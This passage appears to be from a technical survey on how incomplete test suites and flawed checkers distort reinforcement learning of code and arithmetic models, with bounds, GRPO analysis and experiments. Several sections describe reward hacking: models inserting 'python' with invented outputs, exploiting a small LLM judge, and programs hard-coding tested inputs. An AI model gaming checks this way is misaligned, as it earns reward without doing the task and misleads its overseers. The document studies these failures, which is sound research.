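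The figure is similar for bugs written by people. According to the counts in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), 95 of the 357 bugs that Just and colleagues studied were not coupled to any mutant. A bug that failed on exactly the same inputs as a mutant would have been coupled to it, so at least these 95 bugs, about 27%, failed on a different set of inputs from every mutant.

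In short programs, U probably matters more than C. A HumanEval task has only about 11 mutants, so any error that occurs among them makes up at least 1/11 of them, and C cannot exceed 11. If one mutant survives, C(1 − s) is between 9% and 100%, depending on C. If none survives, C(1 − s) is zero and only U remains.

More realistic mutants could reduce both numbers. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites earlier work in which mutants written by language models detected real faults at 1.8 times the rate of rule-based ones. In its own method, the prompt also includes the existing tests and instructs the model to write a bug that they miss, which produced up to seven times as many verified faults. Such mutants help find gaps, but they make 1 − s a poor estimate of F because the model writes them specifically to pass the suite.

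Wrong programs from other models can also replace mutants. Liu and colleagues' suite based on such programs missed only 4 of GPT-4's errors, so the minimum value of U falls from 28% to 10%.

The formula gives the worst case for errors outside the mutant set, because it counts all of them as accepted by the suite. The coupling effect suggests that the suite will catch many of these errors, but the effect is usually stated only as a likelihood. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), for example, says that tests that detect simple faults will "likely" detect complex ones.

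Probabilistic coupling, the closest published idea, measures how likely a test that kills a mutant is to detect a particular fault. *Learning Test-Mutant Relationship for Accurate Fault Localisation* (2023) calls a mutant perfectly coupled to a fault if every test that kills the mutant also detects the fault, and probabilistically coupled if only some do. If 30% of the tests that kill a mutant also detect a certain error, a program with that error has about a 34% chance of passing three mutant-killing tests chosen independently. Measuring the 30% requires a copy of the faulty program, so the method can't set a limit for errors nobody has seen yet.

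### Why coverage sets no upper limit

Code coverage has no similar formula because it does not measure the share of any set of wrong programs that a suite accepts. Whatever the suite's coverage, a program can be right on every tested input and wrong on all others. The MBPP program that recognized only the Woodall number 383 was nearly such a program. If all of a policy's wrong programs were right on every tested input, F would be 100% even with full coverage (derived).

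Low coverage can instead set a lower limit on F. If a share r of the policy's wrong programs fail only on inputs that lead to an untested branch, then F is at least r (derived). Ruling out all errors therefore requires covering every reachable branch, but if r is zero, the missing coverage does no harm for that policy.

A published upper limit does use coverage data, but it needs more detail and stronger assumptions. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied safety systems that shut down nuclear reactors. For each segment of code, they count how many times the tests executed it without a failure (n) and how often it runs per use of the program (x). At 95% confidence, the chance of a failure per use is at most about three times the largest value of x/n. For example, if the segment with the largest x/n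 runs once in every five uses and the tests have executed it 30 times without a failure, the limit is about 3 × 0.2/30, or 2%.

Coverage records only whether n is at least one. The calculation also assumes that each segment has a fixed chance of failing per execution, the same in testing as in normal use. It applies to a single program that has passed its tests, so it does not set a limit on the share of a policy's wrong programs that the suite accepts.

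### From the error rate to reward fidelity

A limit on F becomes a limit on wrong rewards through Bayes' rule. Let a be the share of the policy's programs that are correct, and t the share of correct programs that the suite accepts. Then

share of rewarded programs that are correct = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × F)

If the mutation score is 95%, C = 3, there are no errors outside the mutant set, and the suite accepts every correct program, then F is at most 15%. If 40 of 100 programs are correct, the suite rewards those 40 and at most 9 of the 60 wrong ones, so at least about 82% of rewarded programs are correct. If only 10 are correct, the suite may reward up to 13.5 wrong programs on average, and the lower bound falls to about 43%.

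The next table gives the guaranteed share for other values, with the same mutation score.

| | 10% of programs correct | 40% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| C = 3 | 43% | 82% | 96% |
| C = 10 | 18% | 57% | 89% |
| C = 20 | 10% | 40% | 80% |

When C reaches 20, the limit on F is 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. The suite might accept every program, in which case correct programs would be no more common among those rewarded than among those the policy writes. Errors outside the mutant set also weaken the guarantee. With C = 3 and U = 10%, F can be as high as 25%, and the guarantees in the second row fall to 31%, 73% and 94%. These are all worst cases, and the actual share of rewarded programs that are correct may be much higher.

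Suites that reject correct programs also lower the guarantee, though usually by less. If the suite in the first example accepted only 80% of correct programs, the 82% would fall to 78% and the 43% to 37%.

Rad and colleagues summarize a suite's accuracy with Youden's index, J = t − F. In the first example, J is at least 0.85 whether 40% or 10% of the programs are correct, but the guaranteed share of rewarded programs that are correct drops from 82% to 43%. J measures how well the suite separates correct programs from wrong ones and doesn't account for how many of each the policy writes. On a hard task, a suite with a high J can still give most of its rewards to wrong programs.

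Researchers studying how to choose the best of several sampled answers use a similar calculation. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls the result verification precision. Its formula assumes the checker is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, which doesn't fit test suites that accept almost every correct program and many wrong ones.

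### How errors survive random tests

It is also possible to start from the inputs instead of the mutants. If a program fails on a share f of all valid inputs, it passes n independently chosen random tests with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

The table uses three test counts: the usual number in an original MBPP suite and the averages for MBPP+ and HumanEval+.

| Inputs on which the program fails | Passes 3 tests | Passes 105 tests | Passes 764 tests |
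|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | almost never | almost never |
| 10% | 73% | 0.002% | almost never |
| 1% | 97% | 35% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99% | 93% |

For a random suite, F is the average of these chances over the policy's wrong programs. A few hundred tests detect nearly all errors that affect at least 1% of inputs, so F then depends mostly on how many errors are rarer than that. Suppose half of the wrong programs fail on 50% of inputs and half fail on 0.1%. Three tests would accept 56% of the wrong programs, 105 tests would accept 45%, and 764 tests would still accept 23%.

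Models' errors vary widely in how easy they are to expose. Of the faulty programs that Hamidi and colleagues collected, about 16% failed more than 99% of the tests, while 41% failed fewer than a quarter. However, language models had written many of those tests specifically to find differences from the reference solution, so the tests were not random inputs.

Errors often affect only rare inputs because many of the rules that programs implement have narrow exceptions. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year is wrong for 1700, 1800 and 1900, but right for 1600 and 2000. It fails for 3 years in every 400, or 0.75%. In a function that checks whether a date is valid, the same mistake matters only for February 29 of those years. With days from 1 to 31, that is 3 of the 148,800 possible combinations of day, month and year in 400 years, so the program would pass 764 random tests about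 98% of the time. A test writer who knows the rule can catch the mistake with one test, February 29, 1900.

Testing also removes common errors first. Suppose half of a model's wrong programs fail on 50% of inputs and half fail on 1%. After three random tests, 89% of the remaining wrong programs are ones that fail on 1% of inputs. Training code has probably been filtered in a similar way, since people tend to fix mistakes on ordinary inputs before they publish their code.

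The table does not estimate F for MBPP+ or HumanEval+. Their edge cases are better than random inputs, but a hundred small variations on one seed may reveal less than the same number of unrelated inputs.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) presents a method for estimating how much random testing has missed. It compares testing to a survey of species. Each test input is like a captured animal, and each behaviour it triggers, such as taking a branch or killing a mutant, is like a species. If n inputs have revealed f₁ behaviours exactly once each, the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next input reveals a new one at about f₁/n. The reasoning is that if many behaviours have appeared only once, others have probably not appeared yet.

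An input that exposes the program's first known error would also reveal a new behaviour. So if no error has appeared, f₁/n is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. For example, if four mutants were each killed by only one of 1,000 inputs, and there are no other behaviours to count, the limit is 0.4%. Böhme evaluated the approach on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of automated testing, and the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

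A second paper by Böhme, *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), discusses an objection that John Rushby raised in 1992. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, but software can behave very differently on two similar inputs. Böhme replies that the statistics do not assume smooth behaviour, since they estimate only how often further inputs from the same source would reveal something new. This estimate puts an upper limit on how often one program fails, but it does not show that the program deserves a reward, because a program that fails on even 0.4% of valid inputs is still wrong.

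### Estimating the rate from the policy's own programs

The most direct way to limit F is to sample wrong programs from the policy and run the suite on them. If the suite accepts a share F of such programs, it rejects all n in a sample with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

F ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the suite rejects every wrong program in a sample of n, F could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 programs, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. If the suite accepts one of the n programs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. Drug regulators use the same 3/n limit, called the "rule of 3", for side effects that did not occur in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety.

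This method needs neither mutants nor a value for C, but it requires knowing which programs are wrong. If an extended suite is used to identify them, wrong programs that pass both suites never enter the sample, and the limit covers only errors that the extended suite can detect. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which generates test answers to search for faults in reward checkers, similarly notes that a measured false-positive rate of zero applies only to the generated cases, not to every possible answer.

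Collecting wrong programs from a strong model also takes many samples. If 95% of its programs for a task are correct, finding 100 wrong ones takes about 2,000 samples. Establishing an upper limit of 1% on F for each of 250 tasks would require 75,000 wrong programs. Combining the tasks requires fewer, but it limits only the average F. Two of the 250 suites could accept every wrong program while the average was 0.8%.

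Zhang's experiment shows that small samples can mislead. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task and ran the extra tests on those that the original tests had accepted. This measures leakiness, so n is the number of accepted programs, not the number of wrong ones. On one task, the original tests accepted only four programs, and all four passed the extra tests. An exact calculation, which is better than 3/n for samples this small, shows that the true leakiness could still have been as high as 60%. Programs sampled during training revealed leaks in 74 tasks that had seemed clean, which Zhang attributes to the small initial samples.

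### When training changes the errors

These limits describe the policy at one moment. Training changes which errors the policy makes, so F can rise while the tests and the mutation score stay the same.

Suppose 1,000 rollouts for a task include 400 correct programs, 6 wrong ones that the suite accepts and 594 wrong ones that it rejects. F is 6/600, or 1%. Training makes accepted programs more common. If the number of rejected programs falls to 54 and the accepted ones keep the same proportions, there will be 932 correct programs and 14 wrong ones that pass. F will then be 14/68, or 21%.

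In this example, the policy has improved a great deal, and the share of rewarded programs that are wrong is still 1.5%. But the upper limit of 3% on F, measured before training, no longer holds. Anyone who relied on it would greatly overestimate the reward's accuracy on wrong programs, although the new policy writes fewer of them.

More generally, if no error becomes more than R times as common among the policy's wrong programs, F after training is at most R times F before training (derived). If the policy starts making an error it never made before, no finite R exists, just as no finite C exists for an error that no mutant has.

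Bishop and Povyakalo's main result is the closest published counterpart. It covers systems that face a different mix of situations in use than in testing. If a system passes all N tests and the tests match its normal use, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. If the mix changes, the limit is multiplied by the largest ratio of any situation's new share to its share of the tests.

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which gives a limit of 0.1%. Six of the tests, or 0.2%, cover one rare situation. If that situation's share in actual use rises to 10.2%, the ratio of the two shares is 51 and the limit rises to about 5%, or 4% by an exact calculation. Adding 300 tests for the rare situation brings the limit back down to about 0.2%. Their formula concerns the inputs to one program, while R concerns the programs that a policy writes, but the reasoning is the same. A situation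 with no tests must also add its whole share to the limit, as U does for errors that no mutant has.

Rad and colleagues acknowledge that a checker's error rates may drift as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one checker's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the models producing the answers became stronger. That checker had no reference answers, and the study compared different models instead of following one through training, so Gupta and Joshi treat the same effect in test suites as a hypothesis. In Zhang's runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow. However, this is a share of accepted programs, and it can stay level while F rises, as in the example with 1,000 rollouts.

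Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own programs at the start and end of training. Measuring F requires a new sample of wrong programs each time, because the policy may no longer make the errors in the first sample.

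## How accepted wrong programs change what training reinforces

When a test suite accepts a wrong program, GRPO makes that program more likely. It also gives less credit to the correct programs in the same group, because it compares each reward with the group's average and the wrong program's reward raises that average.

### A group of eight programs

Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one task. Three are correct, two are wrong but pass the test suite, and three are wrong and fail it. A perfect check would reward only the three correct programs, for a mean reward of 0.375. The weak suite rewards five, for a mean of 0.625. The standard deviation is 0.484 in both cases. The table gives each program's advantage, which sets how strongly GRPO raises or lowers its probability.

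| Programs | Advantage with a perfect check | Advantage with the weak suite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| 2 wrong, accepted | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong, rejected | −0.77 | −1.29 |

With the weak suite, accepted wrong programs get the same boost as correct ones, and the boost to each correct program shrinks by 40%. The positive advantages add up to 3.87 in both columns, but in the second column, two-fifths of that total goes to wrong programs.

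GRPO also penalizes the rejected programs more, which partly offsets the error. The average advantage of all five wrong programs is −0.46, so they still become less common overall, but more slowly than with a perfect check. If the suite had accepted all five, every reward would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. The damage is greatest on hard tasks, where a wrong program may be the only one of eight to earn a reward, giving it an advantage of +2.65.

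### Youden's index and the share of wrong programs

Rad and colleagues turned this balance into a general rule. Let w be the share of the policy's programs that are wrong. As before, F is the chance that the suite accepts a wrong program, t is the chance that it accepts a correct one, and Youden's index is J = t − F. The average reward is

m = t(1 − w) + Fw = t − Jw

Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is s = √(m(1 − m)). Subtracting m from each class's average reward and dividing by s gives the average advantages:

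- correct programs: (t − m) / s = Jw / s
- wrong programs: (F − m) / s = −J(1 − w) / s

The gap between them is J/s. In the group of eight, t is 1, F is 2/5 and J is 0.6, so the gap is 0.6/0.484, or 1.24. This matches the difference between +0.77 and −0.46, apart from rounding.

The next step is to find how the gap changes the policy. The simplest case is a policy with one correct and one wrong answer, where a single adjustable number z sets the share of wrong answers through w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training changes z according to how each sampled answer's log-probability depends on it, multiplied by that answer's advantage. Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of the wrong answer at a rate of 1 − w and reduces that of the correct answer at a rate of w. The policy writes the wrong answer with probability w and the correct one with probability 1 − w, so the average change in z is proportional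 to

w(1 − w) × (wrong advantage − correct advantage) = −w(1 − w) × J/s

A small change in z then changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. With η as the learning rate, the result is

rate of change of w = −η × (J/s) × w²(1 − w)²

As long as the policy writes both correct and wrong programs, everything on the right-hand side except J is positive. The share of wrong programs therefore falls when J is above 0, stays the same when J is 0 and grows when J is below 0. If the policy has many programs to choose from, the right-hand side gains another positive factor, which changes how fast the share moves but not its direction.

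The equation also shows that training with a perfect check works fastest when half of the programs are wrong. If all of them are wrong, training changes nothing, because it can't reinforce a correct program that the policy never writes.

Missing tests alone cannot make J negative. A suite with too few tests but correct expected outputs accepts every correct program, so t is 1 and J is 1 − F, which is at least 0. If the earlier estimates of F are right, J would be about 0.49 for GPT-4's programs on HumanEval and 0.29 for Qwen3-Coder's on MBPP. J is negative only if the suite accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones, which could happen if many of the policy's programs share a bug with the reference solution.

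Rad and colleagues conclude that, when J is positive, errors slow training but don't change the final result. At a J of 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. This conclusion holds only when there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. With one, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J leaves more wrong programs at that point.

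### Experiments with random errors

To test the rule, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small general-purpose model, on 10,239 Python tasks. They ran each program on the task's tests, treated the results as correct, and then changed some at random before using them as rewards. The table shows how many of 594 other tasks the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five training runs. It solved 12.8% before training.

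| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the rule well, including the near-total collapse at a J of only −0.1. The claim about the final result has less support, because the models trained with errors were still behind the one trained without them after 1,410 updates, and the team leaves open whether more training would have closed the gap.

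The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because training speed also depends on s. At an accuracy of 12.8%, a check that rejects 70% of correct programs gives few rewards, so s is small and each reward counts for more. According to the equation, training with this check should start about 2.3 times as fast as training with one that accepts 70% of wrong programs. But in groups of eight, the stricter check often rewards nothing, and an exact calculation that accounts for this gives a ratio of about 1.25. The paper links the difference to how quickly errors disappear late in training. That part of the theory favours the check that accepts wrong programs, so it cannot explain why that check did worse.

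Plesner and colleagues tested random errors on MBPP. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result in a randomly chosen fraction of the groups. The reward is the share of tests passed, and the score below is its average on 90 held-out tasks near the end of training. The figures come from the latest version of their paper, and each row covers four to six runs of Qwen3 8B.

| Groups reversed | J for a single test | Score | Change in points (95% interval) |
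|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Reversing the rewards in a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to a fraction p of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign when p is below one half. The model can therefore learn even when rewards are reversed in three groups out of ten. The intervals are wide, though, and the team does not claim that 20% or 30% is safe in general.

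Errors in single programs did more harm than errors in whole groups, probably because reversing one program's results changes its rank within the group. With 10% of results reversed, the final score was 0.883 when errors affected whole groups, 0.863 when they affected individual programs and 0.852 when they affected individual tests. The last two scores are each based on only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a checker. They draw new errors each time a task comes up, so a wrong program that earns reward in one round will probably not earn it in the next. MBPP's own three tests supply both the "clean" reward in training and the final score. A wrong program that those tests accept counts as correct throughout, so the experiments can't measure the harm it does.

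### When the suite always accepts the same wrong program

Rad and colleagues' derivation has a similar limit. It assumes that the suite accepts every wrong program with the same probability, F. Random errors meet this condition by design, but a real test suite does not, because it either always accepts or always rejects a program that behaves the same way on every run.

An accepted wrong program then earns exactly what a correct one earns, and what happens next depends on how GRPO treats programs with equal rewards. Rad and colleagues analyse this for correct programs that solve a task in different ways. Their shares do not stay in proportion. The policy writes the more common program more often, so that program receives more of the updates and pulls further ahead. If yᵢ is one program's share of all the correct ones, then

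rate of change of yᵢ ∝ yᵢ × (yᵢ − Σ yⱼ²)

where the sum runs over all the correct programs. A program gains ground if its share is larger than the sum of the squared shares. With two programs, this is always the more common one. The programs never change places, so the one that was likeliest at the start eventually takes over.

Rad and colleagues' account implies, though they do not state it, that a wrong program can win even when J is above 0. GRPO uses only the rewards, so the same equations apply if programs are divided into accepted and rejected instead of correct and wrong. The suite separates accepted from rejected programs perfectly, by definition. Among the accepted programs, the one that was most likely at the start of training should win, whether or not it is correct.

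Suppose the policy writes a correct program 30% of the time, a wrong one that the suite accepts 40% of the time, and a wrong one that it rejects 30% of the time. F is 40/70, or 57%, so J is 0.43. If the suite accepted all wrong programs at that rate, their share would fall steadily. Solving the equations for this case gives a different result:

| Programs that earn reward | Correct | Wrong, accepted | J |
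|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 40% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 35% | 55% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 28% | 71% | 0.01 |

The reward rises throughout, while the share of correct programs rises a little and then falls below its starting value. J falls almost to 0 because the suite accepts nearly all the remaining wrong programs. If the starting shares of the two accepted programs were swapped, the correct one would become dominant.

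The takeover depends on the training algorithm. Rad and colleagues note that under a different update rule, the natural gradient, programs with equal rewards stay in the same proportion to each other. In the example, accuracy would improve, but the policy would still end up writing the wrong program 57% of the time and the correct one 43% of the time.

The example also leaves out several features of real training. Once 99% of programs pass, about 92% of groups of eight contain no failures and give no signal, so training almost stops shifting probability between the accepted programs. Before then, a few lucky samples can put the less likely program ahead. A language model computes every program's probability from the same weights, so what it learns on other tasks can make the correct program more or less likely on this one.

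### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Shared weights also create the risk that the model will learn a trick as a general habit if the trick earns reward on many tasks. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact check is easy. They deliberately added errors to the check. Some were random, and others were systematic, meaning they depended on what the model wrote.

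The results of training two models with a variant of GRPO fall into three categories. In a delay, training is slower but reaches about the same accuracy. In a plateau, accuracy improves but levels off lower. In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Error in the check | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
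| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

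Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Systematically accepting wrong answers was much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the check accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the models had no signal from which to learn to be exact.

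Rewarding the words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the models changed their answers in different ways to include them. They put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution and mostly kept calculating correctly, but they included "python" by writing something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. Rewarding "python" therefore reinforced a way of answering that gave wrong results.

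Egashira and colleagues measured this with what they call conditional advantage. They take all the answers that contain a trigger and average the advantages that those answers would get from an exact check. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others for the same problem. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

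| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appear in good answers spread with them and lead to a plateau. A rare phrase that appears in bad answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it, but a common one can take over. With the phrase "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

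The checks' initial error rates could not have predicted these results. About 84% of OLMo's answers were wrong before training, so a check that accepted every answer containing "reason step by" accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers. Its J was about 0.85 or higher, yet accuracy collapsed. A check that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of only 0.5, and the model trained with it reached 87.4% accuracy. The initial error rate measures how often the model already triggers the error, not how easily it can learn to do so more often or what else changes when it does.

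In another test, the team removed one side of the tolerance around the right answer, so the check accepted answers that were slightly too high but none that were too low, or the reverse. This check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided one, but the outcome was worse, and OLMo's accuracy suffered most. Rewarding errors in only one direction probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

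The starting model and the reliability of the reward also matter. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never discovered that error and learned normally. When "python" earned reward only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the word at all. Test suites usually produce the same result each time they run on a given program, so they resemble the case where "python" always earned reward.

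Using an exact check in some training steps helped, but how many steps needed one depended on the error. With an exact check in one step in ten, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required an exact check in half the steps.

The closest match in code to a trigger word would be a trick that works on many tasks. When the prompt includes the tests, as it often does for MBPP, a program can look up the three test inputs and return the expected outputs. The program that recognized only the Woodall number 383 did something close to this. By contrast, deleting every occurrence of a character passes the tests for task 11 but earns no reward on most other tasks, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general strategy.

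Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction in their survey. They find that errors a policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, while errors it can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. They put the original MBPP tests in the milder group because Zhang's runs showed inflated training rewards but almost no change in held-out accuracy. They also point out that nobody has extended Rad and colleagues' theory to errors that a policy can exploit.

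Plesner and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in code when they replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score on the real tests was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. The trained model appears to have exploited the smaller judge, but the team did only one run with each judge and did not identify what the model had learned to do.

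### Rewarding the share of tests passed

Partial credit, in which the reward is the share of tests passed, still gives full reward to wrong programs that pass every test. Suppose the suite has three tests, and the three rejected programs in the group of eight pass two tests, one test and no tests. Their advantages become −0.23, −1.15 and −2.06, but all five accepted programs, including the two wrong ones, still get +0.69.

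Partial credit matters most when no program in a group passes every test. The model learns nothing from such a group under all-or-nothing rewards, but partial credit reinforces whichever programs pass the most tests. On small suites, this can reinforce programs that don't solve the task. If two of a task's three tests expect the answer "true", a program that always returns "true" earns 0.67. If the other seven programs in the group earn 0, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it alone had passed every test, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

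Li, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) compared the two kinds of reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, keeping everything else the same. They trained three models on 3,521 contest-style problems and tested them on 403 others. Besides GRPO, they tried RLOO, a related algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the share of test problems solved with one attempt and with sixteen.

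| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, partial credit | Sixteen attempts, all-or-nothing | Sixteen attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

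Partial credit gave no clear benefit when models had one attempt at a problem, and it did slightly worse in every comparison when they had sixteen. It sped up early training of the DeepSeek model with GRPO, but the advantage faded. By the end, the versions of that model trained with and without partial credit had the same result, solved or unsolved, on 97% of the training problems.

Among the groups that gave any signal, 77.5% contained at least three different reward values, so a lack of information in the rewards was not the reason. To find out what the model learned from these rewards, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which none of the model's sixteen programs passed every test. For each problem, they made one small update using partial credit and measured whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average, its probability barely changed.

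The updates from individual programs often cancelled each other out, because a program that passes more tests is not always closer to being correct. In one problem, each cell of a grid must contain the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time when the numbers grew too large, and fixing it would have required a different method. Another program used a better method but passed fewer tests because of a small mistake, so partial credit discouraged it and reinforced the first program.

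Li and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed programs with a correct solution and sort them into ones that needed only small fixes and ones that took the wrong approach. On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), partial credit made at least one program with the wrong approach more likely and at least one that needed only small fixes less likely. Giving difficult tests more weight did not improve the final results, nor did switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards after a third of the training.

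## Training on the original MBPP tests compared with the extended tests

In July 2026, Zhang compared models trained on MBPP's original tests with models trained on the extra tests from MBPP+. Both groups of runs used the same tasks, starting model and settings, so a consistent difference between them should come from the tests. The models trained on the original tests earned much more reward but did almost as well as the others on new tasks.

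### The experiment and its preregistration

Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, with GRPO and all-or-nothing rewards on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Zhang did this five times with each set of tests, using the same five random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) for both sets, one per run.

Every 100 steps, Zhang sampled eight programs for each of 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and all 164 from HumanEval+. Zhang graded the programs from both groups of models with the extra tests, and later repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B.

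Zhang preregistered the experiment by writing down the main questions, the number of runs and the rules for judging the results before seeing them. This stops a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking one. The plan had three versions. The second, written after two hand checks had failed but before any outcomes were known, changed how Zhang would decide which programs were really wrong. The third added the other two models and set the criteria for a successful replication.

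With ten runs, a real difference could easily be missed, so failing to find one would not show that the original tests are harmless. Zhang therefore used a non-inferiority test, which assumes the harm is unacceptable unless the data show otherwise. The original tests would meet the standard only if the loss in average pass rate on new tasks was, with 95% confidence, below a margin of 1.5 percentage points.

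### Higher rewards, similar results on new tasks

During training, the original tests rewarded 58.8% of the Qwen model's programs and the extra tests rewarded 50.4%, a difference of 8.37 points. Nearly all of the difference came from programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These programs are best called disputed, because Zhang's audit confirmed only about half of them as wrong.

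Zhang's paper describes the 8.82% of programs that were disputed once as a share of rewarded programs and once as a share of all programs. Only the second description fits the other figures. If 58.8% of all programs passed the original tests and 50.0% passed both sets, then 8.8% passed only the original tests and were disputed, which is 15% of the rewarded programs. Confirmed errors made up about 7% of rewarded programs.

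On new tasks, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on average. The upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin. Zhang calculated this limit in six ways, with results from 0.70 to 1.07 points. The other two models also stayed within the margin, although Llama's limit exceeded it on the MBPP tasks alone.

These differences are small partly because training improved the models only slightly. The Qwen models gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. The 1.5-point margin was therefore generous, since a loss of that size would have erased most of the gain. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data cannot rule out, would still be about a third of the gain.

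Disputed programs made up 14.5% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and Zhang found no clear trend. The share was also flat for Llama, and it fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong programs should become less common when Youden's index is above zero, as it was here, but only DeepSeek-Coder's results moved in that direction.

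To check whether 400 steps were too few, Zhang preregistered new 800-step runs with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, three for each combination of model and reward. Among groups with at least one rewarded program, the main measure was the share in which every rewarded program was disputed. This share did not clearly rise in any of the 12 runs, while accuracy on new tasks kept improving. The evidence is weaker for Llama, whose results varied so much that a rise of about four points over the whole run would have gone undetected about 63% of the time.

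### Predicting where disputed programs earn reward

Before training the model, Zhang generated 16 programs per task with it to measure each task's leakiness. Among programs that pass the original tests, leakiness is the share that fail the extra ones. Measuring it for 250 tasks takes 4,000 programs.

Zhang then ranked the tasks by leakiness and, separately, by the share of their rewarded programs that were disputed during training. For the Qwen model, Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.80 across 216 tasks. It was 0.79 after Zhang accounted for task difficulty.

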